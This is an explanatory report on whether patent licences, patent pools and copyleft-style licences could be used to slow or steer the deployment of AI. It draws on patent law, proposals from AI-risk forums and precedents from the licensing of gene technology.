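# Using patent pools and conditional patent licences to control the deployment of AI

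## What is a patent licence, and how can it limit the use of a technology?

A patent is a right, granted by a government for a limited time, to stop other people from using an invention. A patent licence is the owner's permission to do what the patent would otherwise forbid. Companies mostly license patents to earn money or settle disputes, and most licence terms concern prices, products and territories. But a licence can also set terms for how people may use the invention. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, suggested that AI developers could pool their patents and license them only to parties that keep to shared ethical standards. Whether this could work depends first on patent law.

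### What a patent gives its owner

The U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* defines the grant as a "right to exclude". The owner can forbid others to make, use, sell or offer to sell the invention within the United States, or to import it. If the invention is a process, the owner can also block imports of products made abroad with that process.

A patent does not give anyone permission to use the invention, not even its owner. The USPTO, the US patent office, stresses this because inventors often miss it. Suppose a firm patents an improvement to a machine that another firm has already patented. It can stop everyone else from using the improvement, but as Mondaq's *Nature of the Patent Right* explains, it may need a licence from the owner of the basic patent before it can build the improved machine itself. Such overlaps are common. A laptop can involve hundreds of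 inventions, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and each may have a different owner.

A patent covers only what is described in its claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell without permission. A product or method infringes a claim only if it contains every element of that claim. For example, in *Tessera, Inc. v. Int'l Trade Comm'n* (2011), Tessera had patented a way of sealing a computer chip in plastic without contaminating its electrical terminals. The claim required a protective barrier in contact with the layer that carries the terminals. Most of the accused chips were made with a barrier that instead touched a coating on top of that layer, so the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld a finding that they did not infringe.

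Engineers can look for such gaps on purpose. A design-around is a change to a product or method that achieves the same end without falling under the claim. WIPO counts the incentive to "invent around" a patent among the system's benefits because it produces alternatives, but those alternatives also make it harder to hold a technology back with patents.

A patent usually expires twenty years after its filing date, but the owner can exclude others only once the patent office grants it, so the right to exclude lasts less than twenty years. For use of the invention between publication of the application and grant, US law allows the owner at most a reasonable royalty, and only from someone who actually knew of the application, if the published claims were substantially the same as the granted ones. The owner of an ordinary US patent must pay fees 3½, 7½ and 11½ years after grant or lose the patent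 early. Once a patent expires, anyone may use the invention unless another patent still covers it.

Patents are also national. According to USPTO's *Patents*, a US patent has effect only in the United States and its territories and possessions. No world patent exists, but an international treaty lets an inventor file one application that counts in more than 150 countries. Each national or regional office still decides whether to grant a patent. An owner with only a US patent has no claim against a laboratory that works and sells entirely in Canada. Calvin and Leung point out that the US patent does count as earlier knowledge abroad, which can prevent someone else from patenting the same invention there.

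In return for these rights, the inventor must disclose the invention in the application, clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. Many countries publish applications 18 months after filing, and the United States adopted the same rule, with exceptions, in a 1999 statute. This is a problem for any plan to patent a dangerous method in order to keep it out of use, because people in every country can read the instructions, but the owner can enforce the patent only in the countries that granted it.

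To enforce a patent, its owner must notice the infringement and go to court, typically asking for money, an injunction (a court order to stop), or both. An injunction cannot stop the US government, which may use any patented invention without the owner's permission and owes only compensation.

### What a licence can contain

The owner of a valid patent can refuse to license it to anyone, and either use the invention alone or leave it unused. The owner can also license it to a single firm, or can offer it to anyone who asks, at a standard price or for free. Another option is a conditional licence, which holds only while the user keeps to stated terms.

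Joint ownership makes it harder to limit the use of a technology. Under US law, any joint owner of a patent, however small its share, may use the invention and license it to others without the other owners' consent, unless they have agreed otherwise by contract. If two firms patent a method together and only informally agree to withhold it, each is therefore relying on the other to keep its word.

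A patent licence is a contract. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) says that a licence must at least specify the owner, the licensee, the rights in question and the restrictions. The restrictions may concern place, time, payment or the licensee's conduct. A familiar type is the field-of-use restriction, which allows an invention to be used for some purposes and not others. For example, a drug company might license a compound for use in animals and keep the human market for itself. The paper argues that AI developers should write ethical restrictions into their licences, but warns that the owner has to detect violations, know what consequences it can threaten, and be ready to litigate or arbitrate.

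### Conditions and promises

A patent owner's legal options when a licensee breaks a restriction depend on whether the contract makes it a condition or a promise. A condition limits the permission itself, so a licensee who breaks one no longer has permission, and its use of the technology becomes infringement. Lawyers call a promise a covenant, which an explanation that Google publishes for open-source developers defines as an unqualified promise to do something or refrain from it. A licensee who breaks a covenant still has permission, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

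The standard illustration is a copyright case about a computer game. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, banned such bots in its terms of use. MDY admitted that its customers were breaking those terms but denied that they were infringing copyright. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), the appeals court agreed with MDY. It held that the ban was a covenant, so players who broke it had breached a contract but had not infringed copyright, and MDY could not be liable for helping them infringe. Adams Drafting's *Another Reason Why It's Important to Distinguish Between Conditions and Obligations* draws a lesson from the case for people who write contracts.

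Owners care about the difference because the remedies for infringement are much stronger than those for breach of contract. In *Tessera*, a commentary on the chip-packaging case, the law professor Field quotes the judge in the game dispute on why copyright owners prefer to sue for infringement, and argues that most of the reasoning also applies to patents. Contract damages generally cover only the loss that the breach caused. An infringement suit can lead to a court order to stop, and it lets the owner pursue people further down the chain with whom it has no contract.

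The first of those points matters especially for a licence written for safety. An owner who charges no royalty and asks only that licensees test their products loses no money when one of them skips the test. If the licensee only promised to test, a court might award very little, unless the contract had fixed a sum in advance.

It takes more than the word "condition" to create one. Tessera had licensed its patents to more than sixty chip companies. Its standard contracts granted permission "subject to the terms and conditions" of the agreement, and added that a licensee was licensed only for products on which someone had satisfied the royalty obligation. That looks like a condition. Some licensees fell behind on royalties, and Tessera argued that the chips they had sold were therefore unlicensed, which would have made infringers of the firms that bought them. The court disagreed. The contracts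 let licensees sell first and pay at the end of a reporting period, so each sale had permission when it took place, and a missed payment months later could not take that back. The opposite rule, in a passage that Finnegan (2011) quotes, would cause "a cloud of uncertainty over every sale". (The buyers were safe because of patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale ends the owner's control over the item sold.)

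Field reads the case as still allowing real conditions, as long as the licensee has to meet them before the sale. On that reading, "you may sell this product once it has passed the test" has a fair chance of counting as a condition, while "you may sell this product, and you must report any accidents" looks like a permission with a promise attached.

### Pools, cross-licences and pledges

One product can need many patents, so several owners may form a patent pool, in which they license their patents together, to one another or to outsiders. Calvin and Leung give the example of the DVD6C Licensing Group, in which eight major holders of DVD patents, including Samsung and Toshiba, offered their patents through one office. A manufacturer of DVD players could get its licences there instead of negotiating with each owner.

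Patent pools normally exist to clear the rights needed to sell a product, and a pool counts as successful when many manufacturers sign up. A pool meant to restrain a technology would use the same mechanism for nearly the opposite purpose. Calvin and Leung caution that a joint refusal to license could conflict with competition law.

A cross-licence is an agreement in which two or more patent owners license their patents to one another. Apple and Ericsson reportedly used one to end lawsuits in California, Texas and at the US International Trade Commission. According to Essential Patent Blog, the deal ran for seven years and Apple also paid royalties. Firms often build up patents with such deals in mind, since a firm with no patents to trade has to pay in cash.

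A patent pledge is a public promise not to enforce patents, or to enforce them only in stated cases. According to Calvin and Leung, Google's Open Patent Pledge lets other companies use some of Google's patents as long as they don't bring patent suits against Google. A term that withdraws permission from anyone who sues is called defensive suspension. It restricts litigation but does not affect how safely anyone uses the technology.

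### Slowing a technology and steering it

People who propose using patents to control AI tend to have one of two aims, and each requires something different from the patent owner.

A patent owner can slow the use of a technology by refusing licences, so that fewer people use it or they start later. The owner can also steer its use by granting licences, perhaps very widely, on terms that shape what users do, such as requiring a safety test, banning some applications or requiring users to keep records. Steering may not slow anything. A pool that offers every patent a developer needs on one set of safety terms could easily speed up the spread of the technology among firms that accept those terms. Steering works like a refusal to license only when the terms are so strict that hardly anyone can meet them.

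An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a new method lets an AI model work through very long documents cheaply, and the model uses it to answer every question. The method has three steps, and three AI firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each own a US patent on a different step. They filed in 2021, 2023 and 2025 respectively. Assume that all three patents are valid, that the owners can detect infringement and win in court, and that nobody yet knows a way round any of the steps.

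**All three refuse.** Nobody in the United States can lawfully use the method, including Alder, Birch and Cedar, since each would infringe the other two patents. The block lasts until Cedar's patent expires in 2045. Even if an engineer finds a substitute for Birch's step, or a court strikes down Birch's patent, the other two patents still block the method's use. Laboratories outside the United States can still use it, while American ones fall back on the older, more expensive method. The refusal can therefore cost a US developer at most the difference between the new method and the next best one. If that difference is small, even perfect patents would slow development very little.

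**Only Alder refuses.** Birch and Cedar license everyone. The immediate result for other developers is the same, because the method needs all three steps. But the block now depends on one patent, so it ends in 2041 instead of 2045. It would end sooner if someone designs around Alder's step, a court finds the patent invalid, or Alder changes its mind or sells the patent to someone willing to license it. Birch and Cedar want to sell licences and use the method themselves, so they have a strong incentive to help bring about one of these outcomes.

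Birch and Cedar license everyone, including Alder, so Alder can use the whole method while its competitors can't. One firm's refusal to license holds back the technology only if that firm also refrains from using it. Otherwise the refusal creates a monopoly, and an outsider might find it hard to tell from Alder's public statements which outcome it intended.

Suppose all three patent holders license the method subject to a safety audit. Each licence allows a developer to run the method for testing from the start, but to run it for the public only once the model has passed an audit. A developer will accept these terms only if the method is worth more to it than the audit and royalties cost. If they cost $2 million together and the new method saves the developer $10 million compared with the old one, it will probably take the audit. If the saving were only $1 million, it would keep the old method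 and skip the audit, and the patents would not restrict it.

A developer that takes the licences and then releases an unaudited model is using the method without permission, so any of the three owners can sue it for infringement. Alder could have imposed the same audit alone, since no developer can use the method without its step. Having three owners makes the terms harder to escape, but only if the owners agree on them. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each demanded a different audit, every developer would have to pass all three. The obvious remedy would be a pool with a single standard.

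The outcome is this clear because the model uses the patented method each time it answers. If the patents covered only a method of training the model, the licensed act would be over before there was a finished model to audit. A developer could train with full permission, fail to arrange the audit and release the model anyway. Its position would then look much more like that of Tessera's licensees, who had permission when they acted and broke their promises afterwards. The owners might still be able to make the audit a true condition, perhaps by licensing training only to developers whose earlier models had passed one, but they would have to do so before training started.

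## How have people proposed to use patents to restrain AI?

The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the rights. Some people want an activist or a nonprofit to own patents on dangerous methods and refuse to license them. Calvin and Leung looked to the AI companies, which already own large numbers of AI patents. Others would attach safety duties to published code and models, relying more on copyright and contract than on patents.

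### Owning patents in order to withhold them

In the most sweeping proposal, a forum user suggested patenting every conceivable way of building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work that people do) in every country that grants patents, and refusing to license any design until it was safe. The user also warned that this could backfire. A government that wanted AI for its military could read the patents and use the designs without permission, while developers who obey the law would be limited to unpatented designs, which might be less safe.

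Another forum user made a more modest proposal in *Patent Trolling to Save the World*. The writer, who admitted to knowing very little about patent law, wanted altruists to copy the tactics of patent trolls, firms that make no products and earn money by enforcing patents. A researcher who thought of a technique that would make AI more dangerous would develop it first, patent it, and sue anyone who used it. The writer found no inventor who had tried this, although the activist Jeremy Rifkin and the biologist Stuart Newman had applied for a patent on human-animal hybrids in 1997 for much the same reason.

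The writer also proposed a nonprofit that would buy such patents. An inventor would apply to it and argue that the invention was both profitable and harmful. The nonprofit would buy the patent and sue infringers. It would probably pay less than a company would, since an altruistic inventor might accept a discount.

The writer's main AI example is Flash Attention, a faster way of running one step of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The writer argued that if an activist had patented it, transformers would be much slower, and AI would earn less money and attract fewer researchers. This assumes there was no good substitute, and engineers had good reason to look for one. The writer was unsure whether Flash Attention could be patented in the US, since a court might call it an abstract idea.

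A second worry was that a research exemption would let academics keep using the method despite the patent. Calvin and Leung report that the EU has such an exemption but the United States does not, so an owner could in principle sue an American university. That makes the plan stronger than the writer thought, but it also means that safety researchers who wanted to study the method would need a licence from the owner.

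Litigation is also slow and expensive. Another forum user asked whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, could delay AI by enforcing software patents aggressively. Someone who works on AI and holds a few software patents answered that the institute would mostly win licensing fees, and that trying to stop a company from using a method would take years. If AI progressed quickly, the case would end too late to matter.

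A commenter on *Patent Trolling to Save the World* thought that the patent owner would preferably need hundreds of millions of dollars to change AI laboratories' behaviour, but might start with less and build up the money through court victories and settlements. However, a defendant usually settles in return for permission to keep using the invention. An activist who settled on those terms would give up the restriction that the patent was meant to impose, so the money would have to come from donors or from separate patents that the activist was happy to license. The commenter considered the patent strategy a better use of money than most of what donors had funded to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, but preferred lobbying the US and UK governments to nationalise their laboratories. The commenter also noted that technology companies outside AI have dealt with patent trolls since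 about 1980, and that talented young people have not avoided the industry because of them.

### Pooling the patents that AI companies already own

Calvin and Leung started from the fact that, in 2020, Microsoft, Google, IBM and others were collecting AI patents while giving away much of their research and software. Publishing helped them recruit researchers and attracted customers to their cloud services. They collected patents mostly in self-defence, since competitors are less likely to sue a firm that has enough patents to sue back. Suzanne Michel, a senior patent lawyer at Google, called this "mutually assured destruction" in 2013. Google had paid $12 billion for Motorola two years earlier, and market analysts thought it mainly wanted Motorola's smartphone patents.

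The paper describes three ways this could develop. Companies might go on publishing research and keep their patents in reserve. One large company might instead start suing and provoke others to retaliate, after which laboratories would publish less, partly because a paper that describes a patented method can be used as evidence of infringement. Or companies might pool their patents to avoid such litigation.

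There has been little litigation over AI patents so far. Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn't Started* (2026) reports more than 32,000 patents granted in 2025 in the class that includes machine learning, up from 426 in 2008, but only 53 district court lawsuits. The article's title adds that the war is "coming fast", since software patent suits often lag behind the products. Even without a patent war, research has become less open since 2020, and the leading laboratories now keep many details of their models secret.

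Calvin and Leung saw an opportunity in the third scenario. A single company could already refuse to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons, for example. A group of companies could go further by pooling their patents on shared ethical terms and expelling any member that broke them. As evidence that such coordination is possible, they cite the Open Invention Network, in which Google and other companies share patents to protect Linux developers from lawsuits. They also suggest that a few firms may come to dominate AI, which would make agreement easier. In April 2026, AI companies set up a patent-sharing body, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL).

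The Linux example shows that rival firms can share patents when they all gain from it, but it is weaker evidence that they would withhold patents from a paying customer. The defensive use of patents also makes an ethical pool hard to enforce. If the pool sued a large company for breaking the safety terms, that company could sue the pool's members over its own patents. The fear of countersuits that stops companies from suing over money would probably stop them from suing over safety too. A nonprofit is better placed to sue because it makes no products that a defendant could countersue over. The companies could transfer their patents to a separate body that only enforced them, though a defendant might still retaliate against the companies.

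### Licences that pass on safety duties

In June 2021, Vendrov and Kozak suggested in *A Viral License for AI Safety* that safety duties could spread through AI code and models the way the terms of the GNU General Public License (GPL) spread through free software. Anyone may run, study, change and share code under the GPL, but anyone who distributes a program containing any of it must release the whole program on the same terms. The terms therefore follow the code however many times people copy it. Most AI research builds on existing code and trained models, which developers were almost always releasing under licences with very few conditions. Vendrov and Kozak argued that if most of this material carried safety duties, the first artificial general intelligence would be more likely to carry them too.

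Their possible clauses include an outside audit and a fixed list of safety practices, such as red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its faults). A developer might have to show a model to an outside safety researcher before releasing it, or give a week's notice with a description of the model but not its code or weights. Another clause, modelled on a commitment in OpenAI's charter, would require a developer to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. A committee of respected researchers, perhaps using an automated test, would decide whether someone had broken the licence, with the courts as a last resort. After a very serious violation, all participants might have to stop publishing work based on the licensed material.

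A licence of this kind relies on copyright, and perhaps on contract. Copyright protects a particular piece of code, while a patent covers the method however a programmer writes it. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that large companies already avoid GPL code by writing their own versions, and that no one is better equipped to do this than the big AI developers. Vendrov replied that companies avoid the GPL because it would make them give away their own software, whereas most of the safety clauses would be a small burden. The commenter largely agreed.

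They were both more worried about a clause that would let later versions of the licence override earlier ones. Such a clause would be useful because people have yet to invent many of the safety measures that a licence should require, but companies might not want to give an outside body that much control over their future. Much smaller demands have caused trouble. Calvin and Leung mention that Facebook tried to add a defensive suspension term to React, its popular programming tool, but dropped the plan after developers objected.

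Also, the GPL's duties begin only when someone distributes the software. A licence that copied the GPL exactly would not reach a company that built on the code and ran the result on its own servers. Most people use the leading AI models through such servers, so the duties would have to apply to use as well.

Schmit, Doerr and Wagner's 2023 proposal in *Science*, Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), added a dedicated enforcer. A developer would release a model or dataset for free on ethical terms, such as disclosing risks, labelling deepfakes or reporting bias. As with other copyleft licences, anyone who built on it would be bound by the same terms. Developers would hand their enforcement powers to one trusted body, which could fine offenders, recall harmful models, issue guidance and encourage whistleblowers. Schmit and Wagner explained the scheme for a wider audience in Undark's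 *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good". Like a patent troll, it would collect rights from many owners and enforce them as its business. But these would mostly be copyright and contract rights in models and data, which are also the basis of the Responsible AI Licenses that some developers already use.

A developer that gives away a model has little to gain from suing someone who misuses it, whereas a pooled enforcement body that keeps the fines has a reason to look for violations. But a private organisation cannot fine people on its own authority. Unless a government gave it more power, it would have to win damages in court or rely on sums that licensees had agreed to pay. Schmit and Wagner describe the body as "quasi-governmental" and leave open who would run it and where it would sit. They expect that developers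 who stayed out would struggle as more joined, because they would miss out on a growing stock of shared models and data. That is plausible for small companies, but the largest developers have their own models and data and could best afford to fight in court, so the body might mostly sue start-ups.

More recent writers have shown little interest in patents. *Amend copyright licences to halt AI misuse and reassert human control*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, proposes changes to copyright licences. On the EA Forum, where people often discuss AI risk, the *Intellectual property* index lists only fifteen posts between 2018 and February 2026, and most are about other subjects, such as drug prices and the forum's own copyright terms.

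### Would the patents spread the dangerous methods?

How much harm the disclosure in a patent does depends on how soon others would have found the method anyway.

Suppose an activist discovers a dangerous method and files for a US patent at the start of 2027. The patent office publishes the application 18 months later, in the middle of 2028. If other researchers would have found the method at the start of 2032, the patent stops American companies from lawfully using it until 2047, fifteen years later than otherwise. Laboratories in countries without the patent, and any that infringe in secret, get the method three and a half years early. If nobody else would have found it until 2052, the patent expires first, so even law-abiding companies get the method five years early, and the other laboratories get it more than twenty years early.

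The plan therefore works best for methods that others are about to discover. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* recognises the second danger, but guesses that most profitable inventions appear within twenty years of becoming possible. An inventor who files only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish the application before it grants the patent. This delays the disclosure but leaves the inventor without patents in other countries.

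Another commenter was more concerned that lawsuits from activists might lead AI laboratories to build up patents for self-defence, as other large technology companies have done. The laboratories would then have to disclose inventions that they currently keep secret. This argument convinced the writer to give up on the plan for AI, though not for other fields such as animal welfare.

The writer may have conceded too quickly. A company's patents deter plaintiffs that it could countersue for infringement, and an activist with no products has little to fear from a countersuit. Calvin and Leung expected litigation to push laboratories towards secrecy. But a laboratory worried about activists could also publish its methods, since nobody can patent a method that is already public. No one has tried the plan on AI, so it is hard to say which reaction would be more common.

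Inventing a technology in order to withhold it also means doing the dangerous research. A commenter compared this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study the threat. The writer accepted the point but argued that gain-of-function research depends on grants and would fade without them, while someone will probably invent a profitable technology whatever activists do. That is a reasonable answer for methods that companies are already pursuing, but it does not justify looking for methods that no one else has thought of. Even a patent on a familiar method could stimulate some research, because competitors would look for ways around it.

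One reply is to patent ideas without building them. A commenter who holds a patent explained that US law does not require inventors to build an invention or prove that it works. An activist could apply for patents on many ideas, good and bad, without running the experiments that would show which ones work. If a laboratory later made one of them work, the activist could sue. AI might help with this. Plotkin (2024), a patent attorney, warns companies in *Are We About to Experience AI-Created Bionic Patent Trolls?* that generative AI already helps people think of new ideas and could make the threat of patent trolls more real.

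But the application still has to teach a skilled person how to carry out the invention. A contributor to *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, a forum discussion, cites Samuel Morse's attempt to patent every use of electric current to print characters at a distance. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim in *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853) because it covered processes that Morse had neither invented nor described. An activist who files a vague idea reveals little but will probably lose in court. A detailed description is more likely to hold up, but it also does some of the laboratories' work for them.

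The nonprofit could avoid this problem by buying existing patents, which the patent office has already published. It would then be limited to methods that someone had chosen to patent. A standing offer to buy harmful inventions would also encourage people to produce more of them.

### What every version needs

The patent proposals depend on seven assumptions. The copyright schemes depend on similar ones, with code or a model in place of the patented method. Even if each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about one in five.

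1. Someone has patented the key methods. There are certainly patents on some of them: Techdirt's *Stupid Patent Of The Month* gives the example of Google's patent on dropout, a common technique in machine learning. But much of the progress in AI has come from training larger models on more hardware, and a contributor to *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* argues that this is too abstract an idea to patent.

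2. The owners are willing to use the patents for this purpose, or to sell them to someone who is. According to Calvin and Leung, Google and DeepMind have said that they hold patents defensively and do not intend to start fights.

3. The patents are valid. Calvin and Leung cite data showing that the US patent office initially rejected over 90 percent of AI-related applications, many of them as abstract ideas, compared with 48 percent of all applications. The office also normally examines an application without hearing from the inventor's competitors, so even a granted patent may fail once a defendant attacks it in court.

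4. The terms bind later users. A safety condition achieves little if it applies to the first licensee but not to the people who receive the model afterwards, and an authorised sale can end the owner's control.

5. The owner can prove infringement, which is difficult when a company runs its model on its own servers and does not reveal how it works.

6. A court will order the infringer to stop, and will do so in time. A court can award money instead, which a rich company may be glad to pay. Owners seldom get even that far: Freilich (2023) observes that companies routinely infringe patents without consequence, though she expects AI-driven analysis and the dispute systems of private platforms to make patents much cheaper to find and enforce.

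7. Competition law permits the arrangement. This matters most for a pool, because its members would be competitors agreeing on whom to refuse. A nonprofit that refuses to license its own patents is on safer ground, at least until it starts to coordinate with AI companies that would benefit from the refusal.

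## How have patent licences been used to restrict gene technology?

Gene technology is the closest precedent for the AI proposals. Since the 1970s, patent owners in this field have tried to attach safety rules to their licences and have excluded uses they thought unethical. Two activists also applied for a patent on an invention they hoped nobody would make.

### Stanford's safety clause

In the early 1970s, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California found a way to insert a gene from one organism into bacteria, which then copy it as they multiply. Some scientists worried that combining genes could be hazardous, and called for a moratorium on certain experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, issued guidelines for work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different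 sources). Depending on the experiment, researchers had to use secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to do harm if they escaped. But the guidelines covered only government-funded research, so companies did not have to follow them.

Stanford had applied for a patent on the method and managed the licensing for both universities. Niels Reimers, who ran its licensing programme, thought a licence could extend the guidelines to industry. In *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents*, an oral history from around 1997, he recalled drafting a clause that required companies to follow the guidelines and send the government evidence of compliance. NIH did not want to act as a regulator, so Stanford weakened the clause. As Reimers remembered it, the final licence committed companies only to "make efforts to follow the safety guidelines, or something like that".

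NIH's records suggest that licensees had a stronger duty than Reimers recalled. In 1976 Stanford asked NIH how universities should handle patents on recombinant DNA, and NIH consulted scientists, companies and other government departments. In *Statement on Patent Policy*, Fredrickson (1978) told a Senate subcommittee that, as NIH's director, he had decided that universities could keep their patents, but that NIH's agreements with them should ensure that licensees "will comply" with the containment standards. Reimers did not say when Stanford weakened its clause, and he was speaking from memory, so he may have understated what the licence required.

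Even people who supported putting safety terms in patent licences saw this as a stopgap. According to the National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977), most of the companies that commented would accept such terms, though they had reservations about making compliance mandatory. Several commentators called enforcement through licences "awkward at best" and wanted legislation. Congress considered several bills that would have applied the rules to everyone, but passed none.

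NIH understood the risks but did not want to police companies, and Stanford, which had the legal power to do so, was badly placed to inspect their laboratories. A duty to make efforts is also vague, so Stanford would have struggled to prove a breach, let alone a financial loss. An AI patent pool that required safety tests would need to decide in advance who checks them.

Stanford might have had the leverage to ask for more. Kramer (1981), in *Licensing Terms for Gene Patents*, reported that the university expected all of the roughly 200 companies in genetic engineering to take a licence eventually. But companies had been using the method for years without paying, and seven of the largest, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, had commented on drafts of the agreement. Reimers was also unsure whether the patents would cover the proteins that altered bacteria produce, which were the valuable products.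 Stanford also had only US rights, so a company might run the process abroad and ship the product back. He therefore set a royalty of just half a percent on end products. An owner who isn't sure that its patents would survive a legal challenge has good reason to offer terms that companies will accept without one, and strict safety duties would have given them more reason to challenge the patents.

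### The Broad Institute's excluded uses

CRISPR is a gene-editing tool, adapted from a bacterial immune system, that lets researchers disable, replace or insert chosen stretches of DNA. It is much cheaper and easier to use than earlier tools. The Broad Institute, a research centre that grew out of MIT and Harvard, owns some of the basic patents. In September 2016 it licensed them to Monsanto, then one of the largest seed companies, for use in agriculture. The institute published its restrictions and the reasons for them in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, written by Rozen, then its chief business officer.

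Broad's licence barred Monsanto from using the technology for gene drives. A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive passes it to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a whole wild population. This could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems. The licence also barred Monsanto from making sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Broad noted that in 2000 a United Nations convention on biodiversity had recommended a moratorium on such seeds. The licence excluded most work on tobacco because smoking is so harmful.

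Broad wrote exceptions into two of the bans. Monsanto could still edit naturally sterile plants. It could also use tobacco as a model organism in basic research, or grow it to manufacture other products, such as proteins for medicines. A legislature could write similar exceptions, but Broad needed to negotiate only with its licensee.

Broad had restricted an earlier licence with much less publicity. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2014 Broad gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights to use its CRISPR patents for preventing and treating human disease. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos, eggs or sperm for any purpose, and not to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

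Broad's terms are easier to enforce than Stanford's. Broad did not license certain uses, including gene drives, so a licensee that made a gene drive would probably be using the patents without permission, and Broad could sue for infringement (though the law limits such field-of-use restrictions). Stanford instead asked companies to make efforts to contain their bacteria while they used the invention. It would also be easier to tell whether a company had released a gene drive than whether its containment efforts had been adequate.

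In 2017, Broad agreed with DuPont Pioneer, another large seed company, to license their CRISPR patents together for agriculture. The joint licence covered patents from Broad and its academic partners, from Pioneer, and from several other owners whose patents Pioneer could sublicense. According to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*, the joint licence keeps Broad's bans on gene drives, sterile seeds and tobacco products for human use.

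The result is close to a small patent pool with ethical terms, and it shows that commercial rivals can agree to such terms. Pioneer accepted them because it needed access to Broad's patents, and other companies had the usual reason to join a pool, the convenience of a single licence. But Pioneer gave up little by accepting the bans. It would be much harder to persuade a seed company to join a pool that banned something it planned to sell.

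### Esvelt's plan to require openness

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT scientist, helped to develop the idea of CRISPR gene drives. According to Guerrini and colleagues, he planned to enforce gene-drive patents against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues that these raised.

This plan was aimed at academic laboratories, because Esvelt worried that a single accidental release could spread a gene drive through a wild population. Broad, by contrast, makes its tools freely available to academic and nonprofit researchers and writes its bans into commercial licences. Esvelt's plan would have made little sense in 1977, when NIH took the view that research use did not infringe a patent. US courts have since narrowed the research exception to almost nothing, most notably in a 2002 case against Duke University.

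The threat of a lawsuit might often be enough to make a university publish its research plan, since it would probably rather do that than go to court or abandon the project. However, the patent owner would not know about a project that a researcher kept secret, and a gene drive could still spread across the border from a country where Esvelt had no patent.

The plan also shows how owners with good intentions can obstruct each other. Guerrini and colleagues warn that different owners may adopt terms that are "inconsistent or even mutually defeating". If a company needed licences from both Broad and Esvelt to develop a gene drive against malaria, Esvelt's terms would let it proceed if it disclosed its plans, but Broad's would forbid the project even then.

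### Two attempts to keep an invention out of use

In 1997, Stuart Newman and Jeremy Rifkin applied for a patent on chimeras, embryos that combine human cells with cells from another animal, to try to stop the technology altogether. Newman did not intend to make one. If the patent office granted the patent, he and Rifkin could refuse to license it for its whole term. If the office rejected the application, it would be harder for anyone else to patent and profit from something similar.

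The patent office refused the application, objecting among other things that the claims covered creatures too close to human beings, and the case ended in 2005. By then Congress had also barred the office from spending money to grant patents on human organisms. The refusal was Newman and Rifkin's second choice. Without a patent they could not sue anyone, and patent law left scientists free to make chimeras. The refusal did reduce the profit a company could hope to make from a chimera, but this matters much less for academic research, or for a company that can earn money by keeping its methods secret.

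In 1998 the US patent office granted a sterile-seed patent to Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture. Critics called the invention "terminator" technology, and farmers' groups in many countries protested. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and it kept that promise after buying the company in 2007. Popular articles often confuse this history. IFLScience, for example, credits Monsanto with developing the seeds.

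Scientific American reported in 2016 that no company had ever sold such crops, but the patent seems to deserve little credit for this. Monsanto made its promise under public pressure and could have withdrawn it. As a joint owner, the Department of Agriculture might also have licensed the invention to other companies. The patent may still have helped a little by keeping out competitors that cared less about their reputation.

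A patent granted in 1998 would also have expired by 2018. Broad's ban on sterile seeds lasts longer because it rests on newer patents, and it covers any method of making the seeds that uses the licensed CRISPR technology. The owner of patents on a general tool can keep restricting an application after the patents on the application itself have expired. This is one reason to focus on patents for the most widely used methods when trying to restrict a field.

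### Who should decide?

Guerrini and colleagues wanted other patent owners to follow Broad's example. They argued that CRISPR was developing faster than governments could agree on rules for it, so people could use and abuse it with few legal constraints. A single patent owner can set licence conditions, and that owner is often the inventor, who may be the first to see how others could misuse the technology. Courts can enforce these conditions, unlike most professional guidelines. Patents also expire, so the conditions give society time to deliberate without letting one institution decide forever.

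They acknowledged that restrictions make a licence less valuable, since licensees usually expect a discount for accepting them. An owner may also be reluctant to make hard ethical judgements and take responsibility for them, and might decide to sell licences for the controversial use instead. The efficiency argument is also weaker when there are several good alternatives to a patented technology. One owner can restrict a use if everybody needs that owner's patents, but if there are alternatives, every owner has to agree, which brings back the negotiations that the licence was supposed to avoid.

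Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies the politics of science, argued in *Nature* in 2018 that governments should use the patent system to regulate gene editing rather than leave the task to patent owners. Europe already does this in part, by denying patents on methods of changing the inherited genes of human beings and on other inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality. This leaves the decision to public authorities, but refusing a patent doesn't prohibit anyone from using the method, and it means no patent owner can impose terms. A government that wants to stop germline editing (changes that pass to future generations) still needs a law against it, and once it has one, the patent rule adds relatively little.

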